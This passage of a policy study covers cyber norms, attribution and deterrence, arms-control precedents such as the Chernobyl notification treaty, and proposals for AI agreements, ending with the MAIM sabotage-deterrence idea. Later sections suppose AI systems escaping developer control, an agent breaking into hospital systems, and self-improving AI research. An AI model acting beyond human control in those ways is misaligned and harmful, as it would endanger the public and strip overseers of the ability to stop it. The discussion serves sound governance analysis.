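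The monthly figures probably include every intrusion still open in a given month, since one month accounts for more than a quarter of the three-year total. If so, faster detection would lower them even if hackers broke in just as often. Mandiant's annual reports put the median time to discover an intrusion at 229 days in 2013 and 146 in 2015. On a rough calculation, that alone would cut the number of open intrusions by about 36 per cent. The rest of the fall must come from fewer break-ins or from break-ins that nobody noticed.

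The blog emptywheel complained that FireEye had not shown where the decline was occurring, and pointed out that the numbers might rise once companies discovered older intrusions. The second point is a fair objection to the most recent figures. With a median of 146 days to discovery, a break-in from February 2016 had a less than even chance of being discovered before FireEye published in June. The objection is much weaker for 2014, when the decline began.

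FireEye at least had no commercial reason to exaggerate the fall in Chinese hacking. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reported that the company cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to no more than $728 million, partly because clients' breaches were becoming smaller and quicker to deal with.

### Why the numbers fell

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord, so neither the accord nor the sanctions threat can have started it. The charges against the five officers fit the timing better, since they came on 19 May 2014 and FireEye's count was still above 70 that April.

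Changes inside China are also consistent with the decline. Xi was campaigning against officials who used state resources for their own ends, and in February 2014 he took personal charge of internet security policy. If some military hackers had been stealing for companies on the side, the campaign would have reduced commercial theft whatever Washington did. China did not formally move its military cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force until 31 December 2015. That reorganization may have kept the numbers low, but it came too late to explain the start of the decline.

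The best evidence that the sanctions threat had an effect is a further drop in intrusions just before Xi's visit. FireEye thought China might have arranged the drop to avoid bad publicity during the summit, which would make it a pause rather than a change of policy. Kevin Mandia, the head of FireEye, gave the threat more credit in NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, counting it among several causes that "all contributed to a positive result".

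FireEye saw no sign of a coordinated change among the groups. One kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another apparently stopped attacking American organizations but still used hacked American servers, probably to reach victims elsewhere. A firm order from Beijing would probably have produced more uniform behaviour, at least among the groups it controlled, though FireEye was unsure how many of the 72 groups Beijing did control.

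Better concealment may also explain part of the decline. Much of the hacking later passed from the military to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, whose contractors were generally harder to catch. One group linked to the ministry broke into companies that manage other companies' computer systems. A single break-in could give the group access to dozens of clients, so a count of intrusions understates this kind of theft.

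Most likely, American pressure and Chinese reforms were pushing in the same direction, and the accord recorded a change that was already under way and perhaps prolonged it. If so, the case is weak evidence that a sanctions threat alone can stop a determined state, but better evidence that a threat can secure a public promise from a government that has its own reasons to change course.

### Charges of violation

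In June 2016 a senior American official told reporters that the government was not yet ready to declare China fully compliant. The two governments reaffirmed the accord in October 2017, but in March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the thefts had continued and cited them, along with other complaints, to justify tariffs on Chinese goods worth about $50 billion a year. That December the Justice Department charged two men with working alongside the Ministry of State Security to hack dozens of American technology companies and firms that manage computer systems. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said this broke the 2015 commitment, which China denied.

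The tariffs imposed a heavy cost, but they were badly designed for enforcing the accord's ban on commercial hacking. They also punished policies the accord had never mentioned, such as pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology. China would probably still have faced them if it had stopped commercial hacking altogether, so they gave it little reason to comply.

In *防止一场人工智能世界大战* ("Preventing an AI world war"), 杨 and 张 cite the accord as a precedent for mutual restraint in AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, though they acknowledge that the decline began before the accord.

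### Eleven norms and a power cut

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) covers much more than the US–China accord. It recommends eleven norms, agreed by experts from countries including the United States, Russia and China. Three are mainly prohibitions: states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, or attack the emergency teams that repair computer systems. Under the other eight, states should do things such as share information, protect their own infrastructure, respect human rights and report software flaws.

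The ban on damaging infrastructure was largely an American idea, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* treated its adoption as a success for Washington. But the ban has serious gaps. It covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so states can dispute how it applies in wartime, when armed forces may lawfully attack some power stations. It also doesn't prohibit breaking into infrastructure networks without damaging them. In 2023 American agencies and Microsoft disclosed that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had been hiding inside US infrastructure networks. The agencies later said the group was preparing for possible sabotage in a future conflict, but it would not clearly break the norm until it caused damage.

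The experts also did not say which infrastructure counts as critical. UNIDIR's *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure* (2021), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, urged governments to define the term, partly so that a country asking for help during an attack would get an answer.

On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus that states should be guided by the report. The same day, hackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and remotely opened circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The hackers also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with bogus calls so customers could not report the failure.

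Ukraine quickly blamed Russia, which denied involvement. No government imposed a public penalty at the time. The European Union sanctioned a Russian military intelligence unit over the attack in July 2020, and the United States charged six of the unit's officers that October, almost five years after the blackout. The same unit had also cut off part of Kyiv's electricity in December 2016, before either measure.

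A new UN expert group tried to build on the list but failed in June 2017. Its members could not agree on how international law applied to cyberattacks, especially whether a victim could invoke self-defence or take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make an offender stop. Cuba's representative argued that such language would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American representative replied that some states seemed to want no limits on themselves. Governments could agree on what no state should do, but they disagreed about how a victim could punish a violation.

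### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, four days after those talks broke down, Russian military hackers released a destructive program, which researchers called NotPetya, through the update system of a popular Ukrainian tax application. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but paying could not recover the files. It spread automatically from computer to computer, partly by using a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency.

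NotPetya crippled Ukrainian banks, ministries and transport, then spread through corporate networks to companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck lost considerably more. The White House estimated the total damage at over $10 billion. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft. This suggests that the attackers did not fully control where it spread.

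Attribution was slow and came in stages. Ukraine's security service accused Russia within a week. By November, the CIA had concluded with high confidence that Russian military intelligence was responsible, according to the *Washington Post*. Britain and the United States said so publicly on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack, and several allies joined them. The delay probably came less from forensics than from deciding what intelligence to reveal and coordinating the announcement with other governments.

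The penalties for NotPetya were light. In March 2018 the US Treasury cited the attack, among other things, when it sanctioned Russia's military intelligence agency, but it had already sanctioned the same agency in 2016 over interference in the American election. European sanctions in 2020 also covered NotPetya, as did American charges that October against six of the agency's officers, none of whom has stood trial. Suppose the attack was worth 100 to Russia, attribution was 95 per cent likely, and attribution was certain to bring a penalty of 20. The expected penalty would be 19, and better forensics could raise it to 20 at most, still far less than the attack was worth.

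The American statement of February 2018 called the attack reckless and promised international consequences, but it did not mention the UN norm against damaging infrastructure. A norm can do extra harm to an attacker's reputation only if governments say that the attacker has broken it. The omission was a missed opportunity because the attack had caused enormous damage and the attacker had been confidently identified.

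Governments later became quicker to name attackers. In February 2022, an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems belonging to customers of the American company Viasat. Western governments publicly blamed Russia 75 days later. By then the invasion had already led to far heavier sanctions than a cyberattack would have, and the attacks continued. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint statement from Tallinn Mechanism member states* (2026), a group of governments helping Ukraine with cyber defence said Russian attacks on civilian bodies were still intensifying. These governments have committed €302.6 million since December 2023, in effect relying on deterrence by denial.

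### Ransomware and responsibility for territory

In May 2021 a criminal gang called DarkSide, which appeared to operate from Russia, locked computers at Colonial Pipeline. The company shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and drivers emptied petrol stations. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that the government had some responsibility to deal with the criminals.

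This was an appeal to due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against serious harm to other states from its territory. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in 1949, when it held Albania liable for mines that damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them.

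Governments disagree about whether the same duty binds them in cyberspace. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* argues that the duty is binding law but has never been applied, and points to the online fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which operate openly from known locations. France, the Netherlands and several other countries also regard the duty as binding. Britain and Israel have doubted that enough states treat it as binding. The 2015 list includes it only as a voluntary norm.

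In May 2021, another expert group's consensus report to the United Nations made the norm more definite (United Nations, 2021). A government that learns of a wrongful cyber act from its territory, or is notified of one in good faith, should take the reasonable steps available to it to investigate and address the act. It does not have to monitor all traffic within its borders, and receiving a notice does not mean it is to blame. Because a notice can trigger the duty, a victim can invoke the duty without first proving who ordered the act.

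At a summit in Geneva on 16 June 2021, Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. Less than three weeks later another gang, REvil, used a flaw in software made by Kaseya to lock the data of up to 1,500 businesses. Biden telephoned Putin and said afterwards that he expected Putin to act once the United States had told him who the attackers were. A reporter asked whether the United States might attack the criminals' servers itself, and Biden said yes.

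REvil's websites disappeared a few days later. Outsiders have not established whether the American government, the Russian government or the gang itself took them down. REvil was back in September. In January 2022 Russia's security service announced that it had detained 14 people linked to REvil at America's request. American officials believed that one of them was behind the attack on Colonial Pipeline. The detentions are the best evidence that a government can act against such criminals when it wants to, and that pressure can sometimes persuade it to do so.

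The arrests came while Russian troops were massing around Ukraine, so they may have been a bargaining move as well as a response to the ransomware demand. Cooperation ended after the invasion. Ransom payments worldwide fell in 2022, but Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, counted a record of over $1 billion in 2023. Threatening sanctions over hacking does little to deter a government already under the heaviest sanctions its opponents are willing to impose.

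### A permanent forum at the UN

The failure of 2017 split the UN's work between another small expert group, sponsored by the United States, and a working group open to every member state, sponsored by Russia. In 2020 the two countries were still proposing rival resolutions. The American one passed in committee by 153 votes to 11 and the Russian one by 104 to 50, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 15 Draft Resolutions, Decisions on Disarmament Measures*. Many governments evidently voted for both.

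Progress had been uneven. Governments had set up six expert groups since 2003, and these had produced three consensus reports by January 2021, according to a draft from the open group (United Nations, 2021). The open group then reached consensus in March 2021, and the expert group did so in May. Both reaffirmed the eleven norms and explained them in more detail, but attached no penalties.

Another open group took over and adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, considers its main achievement to be the creation of the first permanent UN body on the subject. Digital Watch notes that there will now be a single track, which should end the contest between rival groups. The new body, the Global Mechanism, elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as its chair in March 2026 (Digital Watch, *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects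 chair for 2026–2027*).

At the Global Mechanism's first full session, from 20 to 24 July 2026, López confirmed which countries would lead its two discussion groups, one on threats to infrastructure and the other on helping countries improve their defences. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, delegates said AI can find software flaws faster and make cyberattacks possible for attackers with fewer resources. There were also calls to avoid duplicating other UN talks on AI. Each forum could therefore leave rules for AI-enabled attacks to the other.

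The old disagreement about binding law has continued since the move. Russia and several other countries want new rules to be legally binding, while most Western governments want them to remain voluntary, as Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reported. In October 2026, Russia gave the General Assembly's disarmament committee a draft resolution that favoured a binding treaty based on national sovereignty. Russia called the text neutral, but PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* describes angry objections from France and Ukraine, which accused Moscow of trying to control the Mechanism from outside.

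Making the norms binding would not by itself fix what went wrong after NotPetya, because someone would still have to attribute an attack and someone would have to be willing to punish it. The Mechanism has no power to do either, and it excludes many of the people who could help with attribution. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organizations that applied to take part, including security companies and research institutes. A single state can block an applicant by objecting, and Russia objected to 43 of the 50. European countries rejected some Russian applicants in turn.

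The infrastructure norm has not stopped Russia from attacking Ukraine. Its effect elsewhere is harder to judge. Outside wars and the conflicts leading up to them, states have rarely used hacking to shut off another country's essential services, but they also fear retaliation, and many lack the ability to do so.

### Punishment or persistent engagement

Some American strategists concluded that threatening punishment was the wrong way to prevent most hacking. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett made this case in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). Deterrence aims to stop an opponent from acting at all, but computer networks keep rivals in constant contact, and they continually find new software flaws to exploit. Each theft or intrusion is usually too small to justify serious retaliation, but many together may add up to a strategic loss. A government that waits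 for one large enough to punish may respond only after the damage is done.

They proposed "persistent engagement", a constant low-level contest in which a state looks for hostile hackers, exposes their tools and disrupts their operations before they reach its networks. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, adopted the idea in 2018. Persistent engagement works mainly by reducing the chance that an attack succeeds (s in the earlier notation) and by making each attempt more expensive. It does not depend on the attacker believing a threat. Its advocates accept, however, that deterrence works against attacks as destructive as armed force.

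They can point to several operations. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian company that spread political propaganda online. Before the invasion of 2022, according to the *Financial Times*, American specialists helping Ukraine found and removed destructive software from the national railway's computers. Nearly a million people escaped by train in the first days of the war. These are plausible successes, but much of the evidence comes from the officials responsible, and nobody can observe what the Russian operations would have achieved without American intervention.

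FireEye's findings on China slightly support the case for persistent engagement. After a report in late 2014 exposed one group's main hacking tool, the group had to develop replacements, which is the kind of setback persistent engagement is meant to cause. But the group kept operating and even kept using some of the exposed tools.

The largest failure came in 2020. Russian intelligence officers hid a back door in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers used it to enter at least nine US federal agencies, and months passed before FireEye, a security company they had also breached, discovered them. Persistent engagement had been official policy for more than two years by then. Its defenders reply that Cyber Command is largely barred from looking inside American networks, and that no strategy stops all espionage.

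Critics also worry about escalation. Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, argued in 2019 that a rival might respond to constant disruption with more attacks instead of fewer, and that the United States needed a way to tell which was happening. Surveys of past cyber incidents between rival states have found that few escalated, which is reassuring. But supporters of traditional deterrence can cite the same finding, since both sides may have held back because they feared escalation.

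The two methods also lead to different kinds of rules. Public threats need a stated line, such as the ban on commercial theft, so everyone can see what would trigger a response. Persistent engagement is supposed to produce tacit limits as rivals learn what each will tolerate. Such limits can last, as Schelling argued of the nuclear taboo, but newcomers and companies whose systems become part of the contest have no text to read. Rivals also need time to learn limits through repeated contact, and they may have little of it if attackers automate more of their work, as a state-backed group did with a commercial AI model in 2025.

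In practice governments mix the two. Russia had received a public demand to act against REvil, but the gang resumed work in September 2021. In October, Cyber Command and a foreign partner disrupted its servers and diverted visitors from its website, according to the *Washington Post*. One of REvil's leaders told other criminals on a forum that somebody had broken into the server and was looking for him, then signed off. Russia made the arrests three months later.

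## Orbital weapons, blinding lasers and Chernobyl: rules written ahead of need

Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before it did much harm. They banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 and blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had made regular use of either. The 1972 ban on biological weapons fits the pattern less well, because Japan had spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, but no recent attack prompted it. Governments can evidently agree on a ban without waiting for a disaster, though it helped that most commanders thought they could do without these weapons.

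### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature in January 1967. Its parties may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, install them on the Moon or station them anywhere else in space. The treaty does not ban missiles that pass through space on the way to their targets, or conventional weapons in orbit.

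A bomb in orbit was a poor weapon by the standards of the 1960s. It would have been less accurate than a missile in a silo, harder to maintain and control, and able to reach a given city only at certain times. Its main attraction was surprise, because it could come down with little warning from a direction American radars did not cover. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the second-ranking official at the Pentagon, said publicly that the United States had no programme to put such weapons in orbit. The UN General Assembly called on all states to refrain from doing so in October 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty later made this a legal duty.

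The ban came before the weapon but after some warnings of the danger. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The blast put out street lights in Hawaii, and the radiation it left behind disabled several satellites. The Cuban missile crisis followed three months later.

Parties may visit each other's stations on the Moon, but the treaty does not provide for inspecting satellites. Both superpowers could accept this because a few hidden bombs would have added little to the thousands of warheads each already had on Earth. In November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was apparently testing a missile that would enter a low orbit and drop its warhead before completing a full circuit. He considered the missile lawful for that reason. The Soviet Union deployed the system and retired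 it in the 1980s.

A more serious dispute began in early 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear device that could destroy other satellites over a wide area. They said that Russia had not yet deployed it and that doing so would break the treaty. President Putin denied any such plan. That April, thirteen members of the Security Council voted for a resolution reaffirming the ban, but Russia vetoed it and China abstained. Russia argued that the text should have covered all weapons in space.

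American suspicion centred partly on Cosmos 2553, which Russia had launched in February 2022 into an unusual, high-radiation orbit. Russia said the satellite was testing electronics. Other countries can track such a satellite closely, but they cannot easily prove what is inside it. The weapon has also become more attractive than it was in 1967. The United States and its allies now rely on thousands of satellites in low orbit, and a state with far fewer has less to lose from an explosion there. In the earlier notation, G was small when governments made the rule and has since grown, but p has not improved to match.

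### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of American stocks. Diseases act slowly, and weather makes their spread hard to predict, so a commander could not rely on them in battle. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it had good reason to discourage a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. But biological weapons still had military potential, since American trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had indicated that aircraft could spread infectious agents over very large areas.

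The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. States may keep germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification, such as making vaccines. A laboratory's purpose, which outsiders have trouble observing, therefore matters more than its equipment. The convention has no inspectors, but a state that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

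The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization founded in the early 1970s that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government did not believe them, but some independent scientists found the explanation plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Two years later a study by Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

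Even an accident that killed dozens of people in a large city did not settle whether the Soviet Union was cheating. Governments later negotiated for years over inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose commercial and defence secrets. The ban probably helped make biological weapons disreputable, and most states have apparently obeyed it, but it failed with the Soviet Union, the one government that had both a large programme and a strong wish to keep it.

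### Blinding lasers

Lasers that could burn the retina were close to deployment in 1995. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser for use against optical equipment that could also damage the eyes of anyone looking through the equipment, and a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser for injuring soldiers' eyes. The International Committee of the Red Cross had been campaigning against such weapons for several years. Governments adopted a protocol banning them in October 1995, and the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser the same month.

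States gave up very little by agreeing to the protocol. It forbids them to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not to develop or own them. It also doesn't forbid lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and it makes an exception for blindness that results incidentally from lawful uses such as range-finding. Armies also had many other ways to disable a soldier. A doctor could recognize the eye injuries afterwards, but it would be harder to prove that the laser was designed to cause them.

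No army is known to have begun blinding soldiers systematically since then. It is hard to say how much credit the protocol deserves, because few armies had a pressing need for the weapon. States still use lasers in ways the protocol permits. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some Filipino sailors with a laser.

When G is close to zero, even a slight loss of reputation makes compliance worthwhile, so a ban can hold without inspectors or a threat of punishment. Few of the AI capabilities that worry governments are as easy to give up. AI that finds software flaws, for example, is valuable to attackers, defenders and ordinary software companies.

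### Five months from explosion to treaty

Experts wrote most of the rules on reporting nuclear accidents before they were needed, but governments made them binding only after an accident. In *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia*, Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh Phuong trace the idea to a 1963 agreement between the Nordic countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for nuclear energy. The agency circulated model agreements on emergency assistance in 1967, and several pairs of European neighbours signed their own agreements after 1977.

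A worldwide treaty was harder to get. From 1981 to 1984, the United States tried to persuade other countries to negotiate one on emergency response, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Many governments thought it would intrude on national responsibilities such as safety regulation. They settled for advice, including the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Collins and colleagues, who worked at the agency, say such documents were usually seen as good to have, but nobody expected to need them and they sat unused on shelves.

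Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power plant more than a thousand kilometres away. The Soviet government had ignored guidelines that its representatives had helped to discuss, though it is unclear how much they had helped. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had taken part in the drafting, but an agency official told GAO that it had not been active. The guidelines list the Soviet Union among the countries that sent experts or observers.

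On 21 May the agency's board called for two treaties, one on notification and one on assistance, and asked the drafters to build on the existing guidelines. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and finished both texts by 15 August. The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, 153 days after the explosion. Fifty countries signed at once, including both superpowers, and the notification treaty took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

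### What a government must report

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) defines in its first article when a state must notify others. The accident must have released radioactive material, or be likely to, and the material must have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The rule covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, transport and nuclear power sources in space, whether run by governments or private operators.

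The state must notify the agency and the countries at risk "forthwith", giving the nature, time and place of the accident. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures, and keep that information up to date. It must also answer reasonable requests for more information and have a contact point available at all hours. The agency passes the warning on to other governments.

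The main exception to the convention's duty to report is accidents with nuclear weapons. States may voluntarily report accidents the duty doesn't cover, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to do so for weapons accidents likely to harm another country. A state can also opt out of binding dispute settlement, and the convention has no penalty for failing to report.

Most of the practical content came from the guidelines:

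| | Guidelines, January 1985 | Convention, September 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice, mainly for neighbouring states | Binding on all parties |
| Trigger | A possible or actual release that might cross a border and could affect radiological safety | Almost the same test, with a list of facilities and activities |
| Contacts | National contact points on duty 24 hours a day | The same, plus one at the agency |
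| Facts to send | Facility, nature and time of the accident, release, weather, measurements, protective steps | The same, plus the known or assumed cause and a forecast of how the release will behave |
| Confidentiality | Recipients keep the information confidential | Recipients may use it freely unless the sender gave it in confidence |
| Practice | Frequent tests of communications, and joint exercises | No equivalent duty |

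The drafters left out a useful provision of the guidelines. It said that a neighbouring state should be told at once if authorities outside the site had been alerted under a plant's emergency plan and the planning zone around the plant crossed the border. Officials could check both conditions definitively. The Netherlands wanted states to go further and voluntarily report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference referred that proposal to the agency's board for later discussion.

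Without such a test, the government responsible for the accident judges whether it is serious enough to report. The head of the Soviet delegation, Boris Shcherbina, said Moscow had been slow because it had not understood the scale of the accident or realized that contamination would cross the border. If that was true, the new treaty might have made no difference in April. GAO reports that France and Italy raised this problem. The US State Department replied that a numerical threshold would require almost instant calculations from poor data and could discourage prompt reporting. Both points are reasonable, and the same problem arises when an AI developer has to report an incident it doesn't yet understand.

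The weakness showed in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was responsible and reported no accident. The concentrations over Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could also have argued that the event was not significant enough to trigger the duty.

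Chernobyl led states to make the IAEA's notification guidelines binding, but not its safety codes. By 1986 the agency had already published 60 codes and guides on the safe design and running of nuclear plants. After the accident, Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory safety standards backed by inspections. The United States and other countries with nuclear industries resisted, arguing that safety was a national responsibility. The notification rule probably succeeded where this proposal failed because it was much easier to obey.

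### A dormant agreement for AI

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) proposes preparing an AI agreement in a similar way. The London policy institute thinks commercial and geopolitical rivalry makes international AI rules nearly impossible to agree on now. A crisis could change that, but only briefly, so governments should have a text ready.

The preparation begins with a "zero draft", a text written before formal negotiations. Chatham House wants states to settle its scope, purpose, main obligations, technical and political wording, and means of implementation in advance, and to agree in general terms on how to handle compliance. The rest should be modular, so that negotiators can choose the parts that suit the sector and institutions a crisis affects. States could agree to prepare the draft without yet promising to adopt it. They would leave the hardest questions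 about enforcement, sharing costs and limits on sovereignty until they were ready to bring it into force.

Postponing those questions makes sense for a notification agreement, which can work passably without penalties. It makes much less sense for a ban on dangerous training, because the negotiations would mostly be about inspection and enforcement. The Baruch Plan also had a detailed text, but it still failed. A crisis may make governments more willing to compromise on such matters, but it gives them less time to do so.

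Chatham House's example of a rule drafted early is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers adopted hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for those chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons do little harm to the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. American officials had a full draft for phasing them down years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. The draft saved time once governments were ready, and informal talks let countries explore positions without committing to them.

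No sudden disaster produced the Kigali Amendment, however. The United States and China announced in 2013 that they would work together on the issue, substitutes became more widely available, and negotiators gave developing countries later deadlines. The Montreal Protocol already had regular meetings, a fund to help poorer countries and restrictions on trade with non-members. The example is good evidence that a draft can sit unused for years and still be useful, but weaker evidence that one will be adopted quickly in an emergency.

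Chatham House acknowledges that a crisis may not lead to new rules. WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware program, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Chatham House says it produced few international rules because no institution had the authority or a procedure ready. COVID-19 did far more damage, but governments argued over its origin and blamed one another. Chatham House expects the best results when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally, has an undisputed cause and falls within an existing institution's remit. The Option Space, a newsletter that reviewed a similar range of cases, also stresses clear attribution and an established body to bring states together.

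An AI emergency could easily lack all of these. If one country's system harms another country, the victim will want compensation or revenge, and the country responsible will have a reason to dispute the evidence. Chernobyl's fallout reached Sweden whether or not Moscow admitted the accident, and Swedish instruments could identify it, whereas a dangerous AI system in a foreign data centre gives off nothing comparable.

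Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want governments to start building an international AI agency now. Their proposal is closer to Chatham House's than the title suggests. The 1986 drafters could rely on the IAEA, founded in 1957, for experts, a meeting place and a list of governments to invite, and they would have needed far longer without it. But creating an equivalent for AI would run into the same deadlock that led Chatham House to plan for a crisis.

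### A draft for the wrong accident

A prepared text is useful only if it bears some relation to the emergency that happens. Chernobyl was only a moderate test of this, because the experts of 1984 had already been thinking about radioactive releases. But they had mostly imagined an accident near a border, with one or two neighbours at risk, and the actual release contaminated much of Europe. The contact points, the list of facts to send and the general trigger worked just as well at that distance, so the drafters needed only to add recipients and put the agency at the centre. The experts had also advised basing the reporting threshold on "a spectrum of accidents" instead of a single reference accident, which made the text easier to adapt.

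The general clauses could even be useful outside nuclear energy. Watanabe reports in *Multilateral conventions* that the UN Environment Programme soon proposed treaties on chemical accidents modelled on the two nuclear ones. A duty to warn neighbours depends little on what has leaked, whereas rules for designing a reactor would not have helped anyone regulate a chemical plant.

Draft AI agreements vary in the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft treaty text for postponing, potentially for decades, AI that would surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft is mainly meant to prevent human extinction. It might be a good starting point if the first emergency were evidence that a company was close to losing control of such a system. But halting future development would come too late if a terrorist group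 were using an existing open-weight model to help make a pathogen. Governments would then need a different agreement, covering screening of orders for genetic material, intelligence sharing and medical supplies.

A draft that doesn't fit the crisis could also waste the little time available. Suppose political interest lasts six months and negotiating from nothing takes twelve. A draft then helps only if it removes at least half the work, and one that ties negotiators to the wrong subject might add to it. Chatham House's modules reduce this risk, but there won't be a module for an accident that nobody has imagined.

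The more promising approach is to test one short draft against several very different emergencies, such as a stolen model, an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers and an AI-assisted biological attack. Contact points, a duty to warn those at risk, a list of facts to send and protection for confidential information would be useful in all of them. A shutdown order might stop the agent but would do nothing about the stolen model, so it would belong in a separate module. The trigger would still need work, because cross-border harm is a natural test for radiation, but a stolen model may cross a border weeks before it harms anyone, and a warning would be most useful during those weeks.

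## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. They could start without signing an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, also recommends limiting the spread of dangerous AI capabilities and keeping the United States competitive, but critics have focused on MAIM.

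The name echoes mutual assured destruction. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas under MAIM states would sabotage a rival's project before the rival finishes building the system they fear.

### Why a rival's project could look like a threat to survival

The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. If only one state had superhuman AI scientists and engineers, it could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully, and they would be in danger anyway if the state lost control of it.

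Hendrycks and Khoja think a country that was slightly behind might be unable to catch up by copying or stealing, because of what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Each generation would help build a better one, and a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could close it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. But the present gap is weak evidence of how far apart they would be if one had automated its research and the other had not.

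*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular summary by the same authors in TIME, makes the point to Americans by reversing the usual roles. In its scenario, Beijing has overtaken the American laboratories and is close to AI that can improve itself. Washington would treat this as a national security emergency and might threaten sabotage rather than give up its power.

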